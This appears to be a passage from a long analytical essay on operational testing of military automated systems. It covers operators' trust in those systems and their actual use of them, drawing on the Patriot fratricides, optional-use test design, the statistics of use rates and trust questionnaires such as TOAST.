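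Workers' opinions of a system may still matter when its use is compulsory. If a bank requires all its clerks to log in and they all do, their opinions can't predict use, because use doesn't vary. But their opinions may still affect what they do after logging in. One clerk might work from the figures on the screen while another copies them out and recalculates them.

Others may only pretend to use a required system. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) describes a two-year study, led by Stella Pachidi, of a telecoms company that introduced algorithms to help its sales department find opportunities. Its 100 account managers were used to learning what customers wanted over lunches and at sporting events. They said they were using the algorithms but made only limited use of them.

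The data scientists who had introduced the algorithms hid this and announced a great success. Management believed them, fully implemented the new system, and eventually made the account managers redundant. Whether or not that decision was right, the staff's pretence had deprived management of the evidence needed to make it. A military evaluator who takes reported use as proof of reliance could make the same mistake and credit a system with results that people achieved without it.

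It is unclear how far distrust explains the pretence. The account managers may have doubted the algorithms' advice, or they may have liked their old way of working and feared for their jobs. Asking them confidentially about trust might have helped to distinguish these explanations and exposed the low use much earlier.

### A system that nobody can switch off

Porter and colleagues finish their reply with a bolder claim, which they don't explain. They say that trust will "likely still be relevant to measure" even for a system that is built into a vehicle, that nobody can shut off, and that does a job no operator could do by hand alongside it.

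This is the most favourable case for the argument. Operators can't leave the system unused or redo its work. If trust still matters, it must affect something else they do.

Imagine an aircraft that is too unstable for a pilot to fly by hand. A computer adjusts the control surfaces many times a second, and the pilot can't turn it off. He can still decide how to fly, however, and he may leave a wider safety margin if he doubts the computer. Say that testers found the aircraft safe at a height of 100 metres, but that distrustful pilots stay at 300. Ignoring hills, a radar on the ground can see an aircraft at a distance of roughly

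kilometres = 4.1 × √(height in metres)

The enemy can detect the aircraft from 41 kilometres away at the lower height and 71 at the higher. At 900 kilometres an hour, that gives the enemy nearly five minutes' warning instead of less than three. The computer performs exactly as it did in the trials, but the pilots don't trust it, so they fly higher and are easier to shoot down.

Distrust could also distract the pilot. Although he can't do the computer's job himself, he could keep glancing at its warning lights when he should be looking for the target.

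The argument from compulsory use overlooks the people who decide what orders to give. If the pilot's commander distrusts the computer, he may keep the aircraft for easy missions or leave it in the hangar. The use gap would be zero, because the computer runs on every flight, but there would be fewer flights. Tate distinguishes the commander, who needs good evidence before he sends a system out, from the operator, who needs to rely on it to the right degree.

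Too much trust is also dangerous, because a pilot who thinks the computer can't fail may ignore early signs of trouble until it is too late to climb or land. This matters only if the operator could have responded to the failure, but in most vehicles the operator could at least slow down.

Porter and colleagues come close to giving such a reason later in their guide, when they discuss teams of people and machines. A person's trust in the machine affects his decisions, which in turn affect the machine's. That would be true of the pilot even if he could never choose to fly without the computer.

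The defender could reply that a pilot who flies higher than necessary is relying on the computer less. That is a reasonable use of the word, but one of the argument's premises fails under either definition of reliance. If reliance includes the choice of height, an operator can use a system constantly and rely on it very little, so use doesn't guarantee reliance. If reliance means only letting the computer move the control surfaces, trust matters in ways that have nothing to do with reliance.

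The argument does succeed for some equipment. A digital radio repairs small errors in a signal before the soldier hears anything. He can't turn this function off or do it himself, and he has probably never heard of it. His trust in the radio as a whole may affect whether he carries it, but testers have no reason to ask whether he trusts the error correction. In general, operators' trust is irrelevant if they would make the same choices whatever they believed about the system. Fewer systems meet this condition than lack an off switch, and testers have to check what choices the operator still has, because the rule book can't establish that the condition is met.

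### Enforcement as the remedy

A manager who learns that operators are leaving equipment off may see no need to study their opinions when he could enforce the rule. If logs, inspections and penalties make everyone comply, the argument's premise that operators obey becomes true.

This argument is sometimes right. If an officer turns off the watch alarm so that he can sleep, removing the switch would do more good than asking how he feels about the alarm.

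But enforcement makes people use equipment when it is wrong as well as when it is right. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They queried it for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. They had complied with the rules for self-defence, so there was no gap between prescribed and actual use to close.

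*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how crews came to rely so heavily on the system. After the shoot-downs, Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's internal work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode because the software coped badly with ambiguous targets. The Army grew far more confident in the system after the 1991 Gulf War, and by 2003 it held that crews should trust Patriot without question.

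The evidence doesn't establish that a more sceptical crew would have spared the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British inquiry also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement and training, and suspected a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment. According to a further FlightGlobal report, vital parts of the battery's communications were still on their way to the Gulf, and its operators were newly trained. The operators had little to check the display against and believed they were under attack. Hawley gives more weight to over-reliance, which he calls a major contributor to both shoot-downs. He had warned the Army about it in 1992, so he is well informed but also has a reason to see the shoot-downs as proof that he was right.

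Commanders then lost some of their own trust in Patriot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers in standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at a target before anything fired. The batteries were therefore under orders to use the automation without relying on it. A log of the engagement mode would still have shown Patriot running in automatic.

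The compromise failed within days. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them prepared, but he didn't know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. Its missile hit an American F-18, killing the pilot.

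An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought he did not deserve it. The Army had taught its crews not to question the system, and the board faulted an officer for failing to overrule it within moments. Any organisation that requires its operators to rely on a machine risks also expecting them to overrule it, unless the organisation is willing to take the blame when the machine is wrong.

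After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission first, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. It launched no more missiles in that conflict. A policy of unquestioning trust had led to almost complete non-use because the people in charge no longer trusted the system. This also undermines the argument's least controversial premise, that rules require operators to use the system, because a rule lasts only as long as someone in authority trusts the equipment enough to keep it.

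### When to let operators overrule the machine

The shoot-downs don't show that crews should always have the last word, because crews who hold fire too readily will let real missiles through. The US Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's rate of firing on friendly aircraft, two out of 11 engagements (18%), unacceptable. But SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success".

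Freedom to overrule the system is worth having if

mistakes operators would stop × cost of a mistake > correct shots they would block × cost of blocking one

Suppose Patriot made 11 engagements, nine at real missiles and two at friendly aircraft. Sceptical crews might have stopped one of the two mistaken shots but also one of the nine correct ones, saving one aircraft and letting one missile through. That trade is worth making if the missile lands in the desert, but not if it hits a barracks. If crews could have stopped both mistaken shots without blocking any correct ones, there would be no case for forcing them to rely on the system.

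The decision to enforce reliance depends on whether operators distrust the system at the right moments. Enforcement may do more good than harm if their doubts are no better than guesses, but it removes a useful safeguard if they usually doubt the system when it is wrong. The manager can't tell which is true without measuring when operators trust the system and how often they are right, which compulsory use was supposed to make unnecessary.

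How much operators should trust Patriot also depends on the circumstances. Hawley supports almost complete automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who didn't trust the system enough to let it work. When many friendly aircraft are in the air, he wants people to examine its output closely. A single standing order to trust Patriot, or to distrust it, would therefore sometimes be wrong. The Army has moved some way towards this view. It now accepts that the system is not always right and teaches crews how to question its target identifications.

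Strict enforcement may also hide faults. When operators are free to override a device, repeated overrides can alert managers to a problem with it. The Register (2004) retells the account of Robert Riggs, a reporter with a Patriot battery. The battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the aircraft fired at the battery. Riggs said that operators were seeing spurious targets and wondering whether the computer had generated them. Those doubts were useful information about the radar, provided someone in authority was willing to act on them.

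Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board found the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. People who insist that others rely on a system take on a duty to repair the faults they know about, because they have told everyone else to stop guarding against them.

Enforcement can also suppress helpful workarounds along with harmful ones if managers punish every departure from the manual. In *Conform or Workaround?*, employees who used the company's software as prescribed did their jobs better, as did those who adapted it in ways its designers hadn't intended. Those who worked outside the software altogether did worse.

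### What counts as correct use

Tate's condition that a system is trustworthy only if people dependably use it correctly is a better starting point than obedience. Defenders of compulsory use assume that people will use a system correctly once ordered to, whereas Tate's definition requires the system's backers to produce evidence that they do. If operators keep switching the equipment off, that counts against the equipment as well as the operators.

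Correct use may also require disobedience, or at least a willingness to step in. The crew who shot down the Tornado followed their rules, but a machine is not dependably used correctly if it and its crew destroy friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements. For a watch alarm, obedience and correct use are nearly the same, because the officer only has to press a button when it sounds unnecessarily. An alarm that nobody could disable might therefore meet Tate's condition whatever the officers thought of it.

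Orders are least effective when the duty is to pay attention. An inspector can confirm that somebody is sitting at a console, but not that he is thinking about what it shows. Tate says a self-driving car can't be trustworthy if it sometimes needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. In 2004 a general in charge of Patriot asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before "one minute of panic". Porter and colleagues advise extreme scepticism when a programme proposes human oversight as a late fix for a system's defects.

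Tate thinks designers have to deal with these problems during design, because later changes to training or screens generally can't solve them. Ordering operators to use the finished system helps even less, since an order doesn't improve the machine or the operators' knowledge of when it fails.

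## Designing tests in which operators may leave the system unused

In an operational test, typical users try a system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it will work in service. Porter and colleagues point out that these tests are usually unrealistic in one respect, because testers require users, openly or tacitly, to use the system for the task. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether users would have chosen to use it.

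Operators can feel pressure to use a system during a test even if no one orders them to. Soldiers who travel to a test range to try a new drone know they are there to fly it, and the manufacturer's engineers may be watching. A soldier who would leave the drone in its case on deployment will probably fly it during the test.

Testers have a good reason to require crews to use the system. They need to know how it performs in conditions they picked in advance, such as rain at night, and they can't learn that if the crew leaves it off on the one rainy night.

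### What a required-use test reports

Suppose missions succeed 90% of the time with a system and 60% without it. A test in which every crew uses the system reports 90%. In service, crews use it on 55% of the occasions when they should. If those occasions are typical, the success rate is

(0.55 × 0.90) + (0.45 × 0.60) = 0.765, or about 77%

The system could have added 30 percentage points to the success rate but adds only about 17. A commander who planned for one failure in ten gets nearly one in four. The test result was accurate for crews who always use the system, but the commander's crews don't always use it.

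Compulsory use also hides any link between use and trust. Suppose half the crews trust the system and would choose to use it on 80% of occasions, while the other half distrust it and would use it on 30%, which averages to the 55%. In the test, both halves use it every time, so an analyst would find no relationship between trust and use, although in service the two groups' use differs by 50 percentage points.

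*Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) reports on a workshop that ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, held in 2021 to improve operational testing. It asks whether operators are failing to use the AI available to them and whether they rely on it inappropriately. A test that requires operators to use the system can provide some evidence of over-reliance, but it can't show whether they would leave the system unused if given the choice.

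### The mammography example

Aids for detecting cancer in mammograms worked in experiments but not in the clinic. Tate cites a 2015 article by Lehman and colleagues for the clinical finding, and adds that patients' overall outcomes were worse in some cases. He attributes the difference to people behaving differently in experiments, an explanation he takes from a 2008 article by Gur and colleagues.

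Gur and colleagues published seven years before Lehman and colleagues, so they can't have been explaining the later result. They describe a general tendency that might account for it.

Other explanations are possible. Physicians in the clinic may have ignored the computer's marks, or they may have taken too many false ones seriously. The experiments may also have contained a much higher share of cancer cases than is found in a clinic, which would have made each mark more likely to be right.

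A different trial could have helped separate these explanations. Suppose a clinic had assigned some mammograms to physicians who had to consult the aid, some to physicians who could ignore it, and some to physicians who did not have it. If only compulsory consultation improved detection, non-use would probably explain why the optional aid did not. If even compulsory consultation did not improve detection, getting more physicians to use the aid would not have helped.

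The clinical finding is more than a decade old and concerns the aids used at the time. It is a reason for caution when moving a system from trial to service, but it doesn't show how well current AI reads mammograms.

### Making use optional

Porter and colleagues propose that test plans mix two kinds of event. In structured events, testers fix the conditions and have crews use the system, so that they can measure what it can do. In optional-use events, crews have the system available and decide whether to use it, which lets testers see what crews do with it.

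A test in which operators may leave the system unused will probably make non-use look more common than it will be in service, where the crew will be under orders to use the system.

Testers could leave the standing order to use the system in force and enforce it only as strictly as the service normally does. That should predict use in the field better than suspending the order would, but testers will then be watching people break orders. A commander can promise not to punish anyone based on test data, though the promise removes some of the pressure the testers wanted to preserve. It may be best to run some events with the order and some without. If crews use the system on 55% of occasions without the order and 60% with it, the order has very little effect on use.

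The choice to leave the system unused should belong to whoever would make that choice in service. On the Hanit, an officer apparently switched off the defences without telling the captain. After the Patriot shoot-downs, the Air Force stopped the batteries from firing. If testers let only the console operator decline to use the system, they will miss cases in which a commander would have left the whole system at base.

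Crews also need another way to do the task. If testers have taken away the paper charts, a crew that dislikes the new navigation computer has no real alternative to it.

Declining to use the system should have about the same consequences for the crew in a test as it does in service. If crews have to fill in a form each time they leave the system off, they will use it more than they would in service, because using it is easier than doing the paperwork. They will use it less if declining lets them finish early.

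### Threats, false alarms and time

The rarity of threats is the hardest condition to reproduce realistically in a test. Testers schedule threats because a missile-warning device produces no data on detection if there are no missiles to detect. But crews who know that an attack is coming have a strong reason to leave the device on.

The operator whose chance of meeting a threat was 1 in 10,000 on each watch switched his equipment off because its drawbacks came to 110 and its expected benefit to 90. If testers stage an attack on one watch in ten, the expected benefit rises a thousandfold, provided he takes a simulated loss as seriously as a real one. He then leaves the equipment on throughout the test and switches it off again afterward.

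Staged threats also raise the share of alerts that are correct. The detector in the earlier example gave about 14 false alarms a day and met one real threat a week, so about 1% of its alerts were correct. If testers stage 20 threats in two days, the crew will hear about 28 false alarms and 20 correct alerts. Roughly 40% of the alerts will then be correct, so the crew won't learn to ignore them.

Testers can avoid this problem by measuring use and performance separately. They can stage many attacks in the structured events to find out whether the device works. They can then observe long, quiet periods, with occasional threats at unpredictable times, to see whether the crews leave the device on.

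Porter and colleagues note that operational tests often include only fairly undemanding scenarios, but a heavy workload can change how operators use the system. When people have too much to do, they drop some tasks, and looking after the new system may be one of them. But a heavy workload can also increase reliance. An operator who checks everything the system does when he has time may stop checking when he is busy and let it work alone. Testers can't tell in advance which will happen, so they need to observe the same crews under both light and heavy workloads.

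Porter and colleagues also want units to have a long "burn-in period" with a system before formal testing. Their main concern is complacency, which usually takes time to develop, but so does irritation. If a device gives one false alarm a week on average, a crew on a two-day trial has about a three in four chance of hearing none and could sincerely report that the device was no trouble.

Operators may use new equipment more at first because it is exciting, or less because it is confusing. A fixed period of use before the test, such as two weeks, may be too short for one device and longer than necessary for another. Testers would do better to track the use rate weekly and start the formal test once it levels off.

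An observer can spoil the test just by asking why the screen is dark, because the crew will then turn it on and probably leave it on. Observers should save such questions for the end of the whole test, since a crew that has to explain itself after the first mission will behave differently on the second. The manufacturer's staff should stay out of sight. Automatic logs can replace some observers, although crews may still behave better if they know about the logs.

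Safety limits when testers can let operators leave a system unused. For example, airline crews should not experiment with ignoring collision warnings in real traffic, but they can do so in a simulator.

### Why used and unused missions can't be compared

When use is optional, comparing the missions on which crews used the system with those on which they didn't can be badly misleading, because the crews chose which missions fell into each group.

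Suppose half the missions are easy and half are hard. The system raises the success rate from 80% to 98% on easy missions and from 40% to 82% on hard ones, so the average is 60% without it and 90% with it. Suppose also that crews find the system awkward under pressure, so they use it on 90% of easy missions but only 20% of hard ones, or 55% of missions overall.

The missions with the system are now mostly easy, and 95% succeed. The missions without it are mostly hard, and 44% succeed. The system appears to raise the success rate by 51 percentage points, when it really raises it by 30. If crews instead saved it for the hard missions, it would appear to add only 9.

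| Where crews use the system | Success when used | Success when unused | Apparent benefit | Success on all missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on easy and hard missions | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 77% |
| 90% of easy, 20% of hard | 95% | 44% | 51 points | 72% |
| 20% of easy, 90% of hard | 85% | 76% | 9 points | 81% |

The system and the overall use rate are the same in each row, so a use rate of 55% is not enough to predict success in service. The result also depends on which 55%, and the system looks best under the pattern of use in which it does the least good.

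Testers could compare missions of the same difficulty. That works here because only difficulty influences whether crews use the system. But real crews also respond to many things testers don't record, such as fatigue or persistent radio static.

Freeman, Avery and Wojton (2017) observe in *Users Are Part of the System* that even software that behaves predictably by itself can produce varying outcomes when error-prone people use it over unreliable networks. They treat the user as part of the experimental design, along with the engineering.

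### Assigning missions at random

Before each mission, testers randomly assign it to one of three groups. In the first, the crew must use the system. In the second, they may choose whether to use it. In the third, they don't have it. With enough missions, the groups will have about the same mix of difficulty, weather, crew fatigue and factors nobody thought to record.

If crews behave as in the table's second row, the expected success rates are 90% with required use, 72% with optional use and 60% with no system. Each comparison answers a different question:

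| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Required use minus no system | 30 points | What the system adds if crews always use it |
| Optional use minus no system | 12 points | What crews gain from having the system when they choose whether to use it |
| Required use minus optional use | 18 points | What crews lose by leaving it off |

A buyer should care most about the second figure if the service enforces its rules weakly. A manager considering spending money on training or enforcement should look at the third, because it is the most the service could recover if crews used the system every time.

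Testers must compare missions by their randomly assigned group, regardless of what the crew did. If a crew in the required-use group leaves the system off, the mission still belongs to that group. Moving it to the no-system group would bring back the selection bias that random assignment was meant to prevent, because crews may defy the order on unusual missions.

The same results can show whether crews choose well. Having the system available raised the success rate by 12.3 points across all the optional missions, but crews used it on only 55% of them. The average benefit on the missions where they used it was therefore

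12.3 ÷ 0.55 = 22 points

Leaving it off cost 17.7 points across all the optional missions, and crews left it off on 45% of them. The average benefit they gave up on those missions was

17.7 ÷ 0.45 = 39 points

These crews are choosing not to use the system on the missions where it would help most. Either their trust in it is poorly calibrated or something else, such as an awkward screen, is hindering them. Testers can discover this pattern without knowing which missions were hard.

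The calculation assumes that an unused system has no effect. That is reasonable for a switch on a console but less so for a heavy jammer that a patrol carries and never turns on. The calculation also assumes that crews use the system equally well whether they chose to or had to. A crew under orders may make little effort to use it well, in which case the estimate of 39 points is too low.

Optional use sometimes produces better results than required use. A scouting drone might, for example, raise the success rate from 60% to 95% in open country but lower it to 50% in towns, where its noise gives the patrol away. If missions divide evenly between the two, patrols that always fly the drone succeed 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for patrols that fly it only in open country. The order to use it therefore needs to change, even though an inspector who saw the 50% use gap would want to close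 it.

If testers draw lots for missions and the same crew takes part in all three groups, a crew that had to use the system on Monday may keep using it on Tuesday out of habit. Testers can reduce this effect by keeping each crew under one rule for several days or for the whole test. Keeping crews under one rule for the whole test requires more crews, because one unusually good crew could otherwise determine the result.

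Testers have to consider which crews they assign to each group. Porter and colleagues complain that testers usually take whichever operators are available and make little effort to control who does which trial. If the most skilled crews all end up in the required-use group, their skill will make the system look more effective than it is.

### What US guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must examine how well people and the machine work together, using measures that include usability, accuracy, response time and workload. They must also establish what the system, "including the human", is supposed to do and what might prevent it from doing so.

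An operator who switches the system off could obviously prevent it from succeeding, so a test manager could use that wording to justify test events in which operators may leave the system unused. The department also wants evaluation to continue after a system enters service, when testers could compare the use they forecast with crews' actual use. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it does not cover a chatbot that drafts plans for staff officers.

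The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is advisory and mainly covers earlier tests, while engineers are still developing a system. The department expects testers to measure a system's trustworthiness and military leaders to manage personal differences in trust through education and training.

The department gives non-use some attention in the guidebook, warning that operators may refuse to trust a system and that commanders may not use one in new situations where it would be effective. It also says that questionnaires alone are not enough to evaluate a team of people and machines, and recommends measuring how well each understands the situation and communicates with the other.

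But the guidebook's discussion of trust and its methods for testing such teams don't include events in which operators may decline to use the system. The nearest recommendation is to test how the system performs with and without human involvement, including cases where a person should step in and doesn't. Those tests wouldn't measure how often operators try to do the job without the system, as an optional-use event would.

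The guidebook also excludes aids that inform a person's decision but take no physical action. It would probably not cover a military version of TCAS or of a ship's watch alarm, although operators can ignore such devices more easily than almost any others. Advice on decision aids that use AI would fit more naturally in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025).

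If the department ever asks for voluntary use rates, it should be careful about turning them into a pass mark. Its September guidebook cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The guidebook was discussing numerical limits in policy, but the law applies here too. A programme that needs 80% voluntary use to survive will find ways to encourage operators to use the system, and the rate will then be a poorer measure of what they would choose on their own.

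### Do optional events waste scarce trials?

Live trials are expensive, and a test manager may object that he can't afford to let crews decline. Suppose he has money for 60 missions. If he requires use on all of them, he gets 60 results for the system. If he divides them equally among the three groups, he gets only 20 from the required-use group, and the margin of error on his estimate of how well the system works becomes about 1.7 times as wide. In the optional group, crews will leave the system off on about nine of their 20 missions.

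He does lose some precision, but the loss is smaller than it looks. With 60 required missions he would have a more precise estimate of the 90%, but the figure in service is 72%, and he could not discover that error by adding more required missions.

Porter and colleagues suggest that free-flowing events can fill gaps in the formal test plan if the system records its own data. In the example, crews would use the system on about 11 of the 20 optional missions, nine easy and two hard. The nine easy missions could replace some of the easy ones in the plan, leaving more of the required missions for hard conditions. The manager should make such substitutions sparingly, because even among easy missions crews may have picked the ones that suited the system.

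Missions on which crews decline to use the system can still provide useful data. For capabilities that are too dangerous to field immediately, Porter and colleagues propose having a system compute what it would have done without acting on it. Testers could similarly run a declined system with its output hidden from the crew, then check whether its advice would have been right, although they still wouldn't know whether the crew would have followed it.

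Testers can also make savings by using time that the programme has already paid for. Crews need a familiarisation period anyway, and Porter and colleagues note that testers can use it to gather data if the system records its own. Testers can also observe crews during ordinary training exercises. The no-system group may also help show whether the system reduces operators' workload, which Porter and colleagues recommend testing through trials with and without the system.

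Existing standards of human performance may not be an adequate substitute for the no-system group. The department recommends using them as the baseline for judging autonomous systems, but admits that suitable standards may not exist. Any that do exist come from other crews on other missions, so a difference between them and the test results may not be due to the system.

In some programmes the manager is right to refuse a test in which crews may leave the system unused. Early in development, when engineers don't know whether the device works, it is too soon to test whether crews would choose to use it. And if a missile-defence programme can afford only four live interceptors, it shouldn't use one to find out whether the crew would choose to fire. Testers can study that choice in a simulator, and observe ordinary watches to learn whether crews keep the system on when no missile is coming.

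## Measuring use, reliance and trust

Testers who watch crews on ordinary duty can count how often the crews use a system, but to calculate a rate they also need to know how often the rule required its use. The system's log can't show this, because a device that is off usually records nothing and one left at base has no record of trips made without it. An analyst with only the log may conclude that crews used the system every time they were required to.

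Testers should list the occasions when use was prescribed from a source other than the system's log, preferably before anyone opens the log. If an order requires convoys to run a drone detector whenever they leave base, testers can list the trips from the gate register and confirm them with the trucks' satellite tracks. On a ship, they could use the watch rota and the voyage plan.

Some trips will be hard to classify. For example, a truck may drive 200 metres outside the fence to fetch fuel, and someone has to decide whether the order covered that trip. A person who already knows that the detector was off may be tempted to say the order didn't apply. It is safer for two people to classify every trip and settle their disagreements before either sees the log.

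If the order applies only when drones are a threat, the list should be based on that day's threat assessment. Otherwise testers will blame crews for ignoring a danger nobody told them about.

### What to record on each trip

Testers first need to know whether the detector was aboard and working, because they should count breakdowns separately. They also need to know when the crew turned it on and off. A crew that switches it off ten minutes before the end of a two-hour trip has run it for 92% of the trip, so the test plan has to specify in advance whether that counts as use.

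Usage records need separate entries for mode and volume. A power log for the Stark's warning receiver would have looked normal even though the operator had muted the alarm.

For each alert, testers should record the time, what the crew did and how long they took. A log of button presses alone will make crews seem more responsive than they are, because a crew may press the button just to stop the noise, without looking for the drone. Testers should also establish, where they can, whether a drone was really there.

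Rechecking is harder to observe. If the detector is meant to free a soldier from watching the sky, the time he still spends watching shows how little he relies on the detector. Cameras can record this. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how US Army researchers spent a month with soldiers training and exercising with new autonomous equipment. They clipped body cameras to the operators, attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, and filmed from tripods. Such recordings take a lot of work to analyse, and the researchers were still working through theirs when they published.

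Testers could also use eye trackers. NASA's *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* set out to test an earlier impression that people look less at automation when they trust it more. But a soldier may look at the detector's screen either to check up on the detector or just to read its output, so testers would learn more from how often he looks at the sky.

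Only the crew can say why the detector was off. At the end of the test, testers can go through the list of trips with each crew and ask about those made with the detector off. Crews may not remember every trip clearly by then, but the list should help. Testers should let a crew give several reasons for the same trip.

### Equipment that records its own data

Observers can't follow every convoy, so most of the data has to come from the equipment. Porter and colleagues propose that nearly all military AI and autonomous systems should have a built-in infrastructure for recording data (BIRD). At a minimum, BIRD would record each system's inputs and what the system did in response. Ideally it would also record the steps in between, so that engineers could find where an error began.

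Porter and colleagues think there is no hope of having people write all this down, because there is too much of it and human descriptions are too coarse. Two scenes that look alike to an observer may be very different inputs to the machine.

A BIRD includes a recorder and secure means of collecting, sending and storing the data, so that testers can learn from exercises and real missions as well as formal trials. Early in testing, engineers may need to record almost everything. After fielding, a smaller set of measurements may be enough, with the option of adding others after an accident. Porter and colleagues want programmes to write all this into their formal requirements, because they expect chaos if it is added late.

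The BIRD was designed mainly to explain the machine's decisions, so one built as described might still miss the gap between prescribed and actual use. It would also need to record mode changes, volume settings and the operator's responses. If the recorder shares the detector's power switch, a crew that turns off the detector also stops the recording. A separate battery and clock would solve that problem, but the analyst would still need the gate register to know when the detector should have been on.

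The data also needs protection. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy who could read it might partly reverse-engineer the system, and one who could alter it might corrupt the system's training or evaluation. Even without reverse-engineering the system, an enemy would find a log of when crews leave their defences off useful.

### How much forty trips can show

Suppose the order required the detector on 40 trips, and crews used it on 28 of them. The use rate is 70%, but another 40 trips would probably give a different figure. Testers can express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One good version, the Wilson interval, is

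[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of occasions, and z is 1.96. For 28 trips out of 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The crews may really leave the detector off nearly half the time, or less than one time in five.

A small sample can be enough to answer some questions. In the European radar data on TCAS, two of the 38 pilots in level flight (5%, with an uncertainty interval of about 1% to 17%) followed an instruction to climb or descend. The estimate is imprecise, but it is very unlikely that most such pilots followed the instruction, as judged by the test used.

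Even when testers observe no lapses, crews may sometimes leave the equipment off. Suppose crews use the detector on all 30 trips that testers observe. If they actually left it off 10% of the time, the probability of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a gap much above 10% is unlikely. But if they left it off 5% of the time, the same result would occur about one time in five. As a rule of thumb, after n occasions without a lapse, the true gap could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, so testers would need about 300 trips without a lapse to show that it is below 1%.

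These calculations assume that each trip is independent of the others, but crews have habits. If the 40 trips came from eight crews who made five each, and some crews nearly always use the detector while others rarely do, the fifth trip by the same crew adds little information. Statisticians describe this with a within-crew correlation. It is 0 if trips by the same crew are no more alike than trips by different crews, and 1 if each crew always does the same thing. The adjustment is

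effective number of occasions = total occasions ÷ [1 + (occasions per crew − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.5 within crews, the 40 trips carry as much information as about 13 independent trips (40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The interval widens to roughly 43% to 88%, and even that is too narrow because the approximation is unreliable with only eight crews.

Watching the same eight crews for longer would barely help. If the correlation between trips by the same crew is 0.5, no number of trips from eight crews can give more information than 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 independent trips, whereas observing 40 crews once each would give 40. Testers should generally spend spare money on more crews, but they need repeated trips from some crews to estimate the correlation.

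### What the trust questionnaires ask

Even a precise use rate doesn't show whether distrust kept the detector off. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and the most widely used one comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built it by asking 120 students to rate how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. The more closely a word was related to trust, the less closely it tended to be related to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95), so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one scale.

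The 12 statements in the trust questionnaire were written from clusters of words. Users rate from 1 to 7, for example, how confident they are in the system or how deceptive they find it. Researchers then reverse the ratings of the five statements about distrust and combine all 12 into one score.

A person can both trust and distrust the same machine, even though the words are opposites. A soldier, for example, may think a detector very capable and still be suspicious of it. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six Army studies and found two related factors. People tended to give similar answers to all the trust statements and similar answers to all the distrust statements, but the two sets were only partly linked. Spain and colleagues had reached the same conclusion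 in a 2008 study of 60 students.

The distinction between trust and distrust may matter in practice. In one of the Army studies, with 20 participants, trust ratings followed the machine's perceived reliability in all four trials, but distrust ratings clearly did so in only one. Wright and colleagues recommend scoring the two separately.

Some of the split could come from the wording, because the five distrust statements come first and people may answer a run of negative statements similarly whatever they are about. The twelfth statement, on familiarity, also fits poorly with the rest, perhaps because a soldier can be very familiar with a detector he knows is useless.

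Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) ask whether the scale pushes ratings upwards in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*. If it does, an average of 5 out of 7 doesn't necessarily indicate high trust, and comparing two groups' scores is safer than interpreting one score alone.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published a shorter alternative, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in 2020. According to the abstract of a lecture on TOAST in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019), existing scales attributed intentions to fairly simple machines, which annoyed operators and led to poor data. A soldier asked whether a drone detector is deceptive may not take the next question seriously.

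TOAST has nine statements, which users also rate from 1 to 7. Four concern users' understanding of what the system should do, what it can do, what its limits are and how it carries out its tasks. The other five concern performance, including whether the system helps users achieve their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, gives information they are comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them.

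A tester should report the scores for understanding and performance separately. A soldier who understands a bad detector perfectly might give 7 to every statement about understanding and 2 to every statement about performance. His average would be 4.2, the same as that of a soldier with a vague, lukewarm opinion of a good detector.

Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian sample. In both, the answers fell into the two expected groups, and the scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. These results are reasonable evidence that TOAST measures something like trust, but they aren't evidence about what people later do with a machine.

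### Do the scores predict use?

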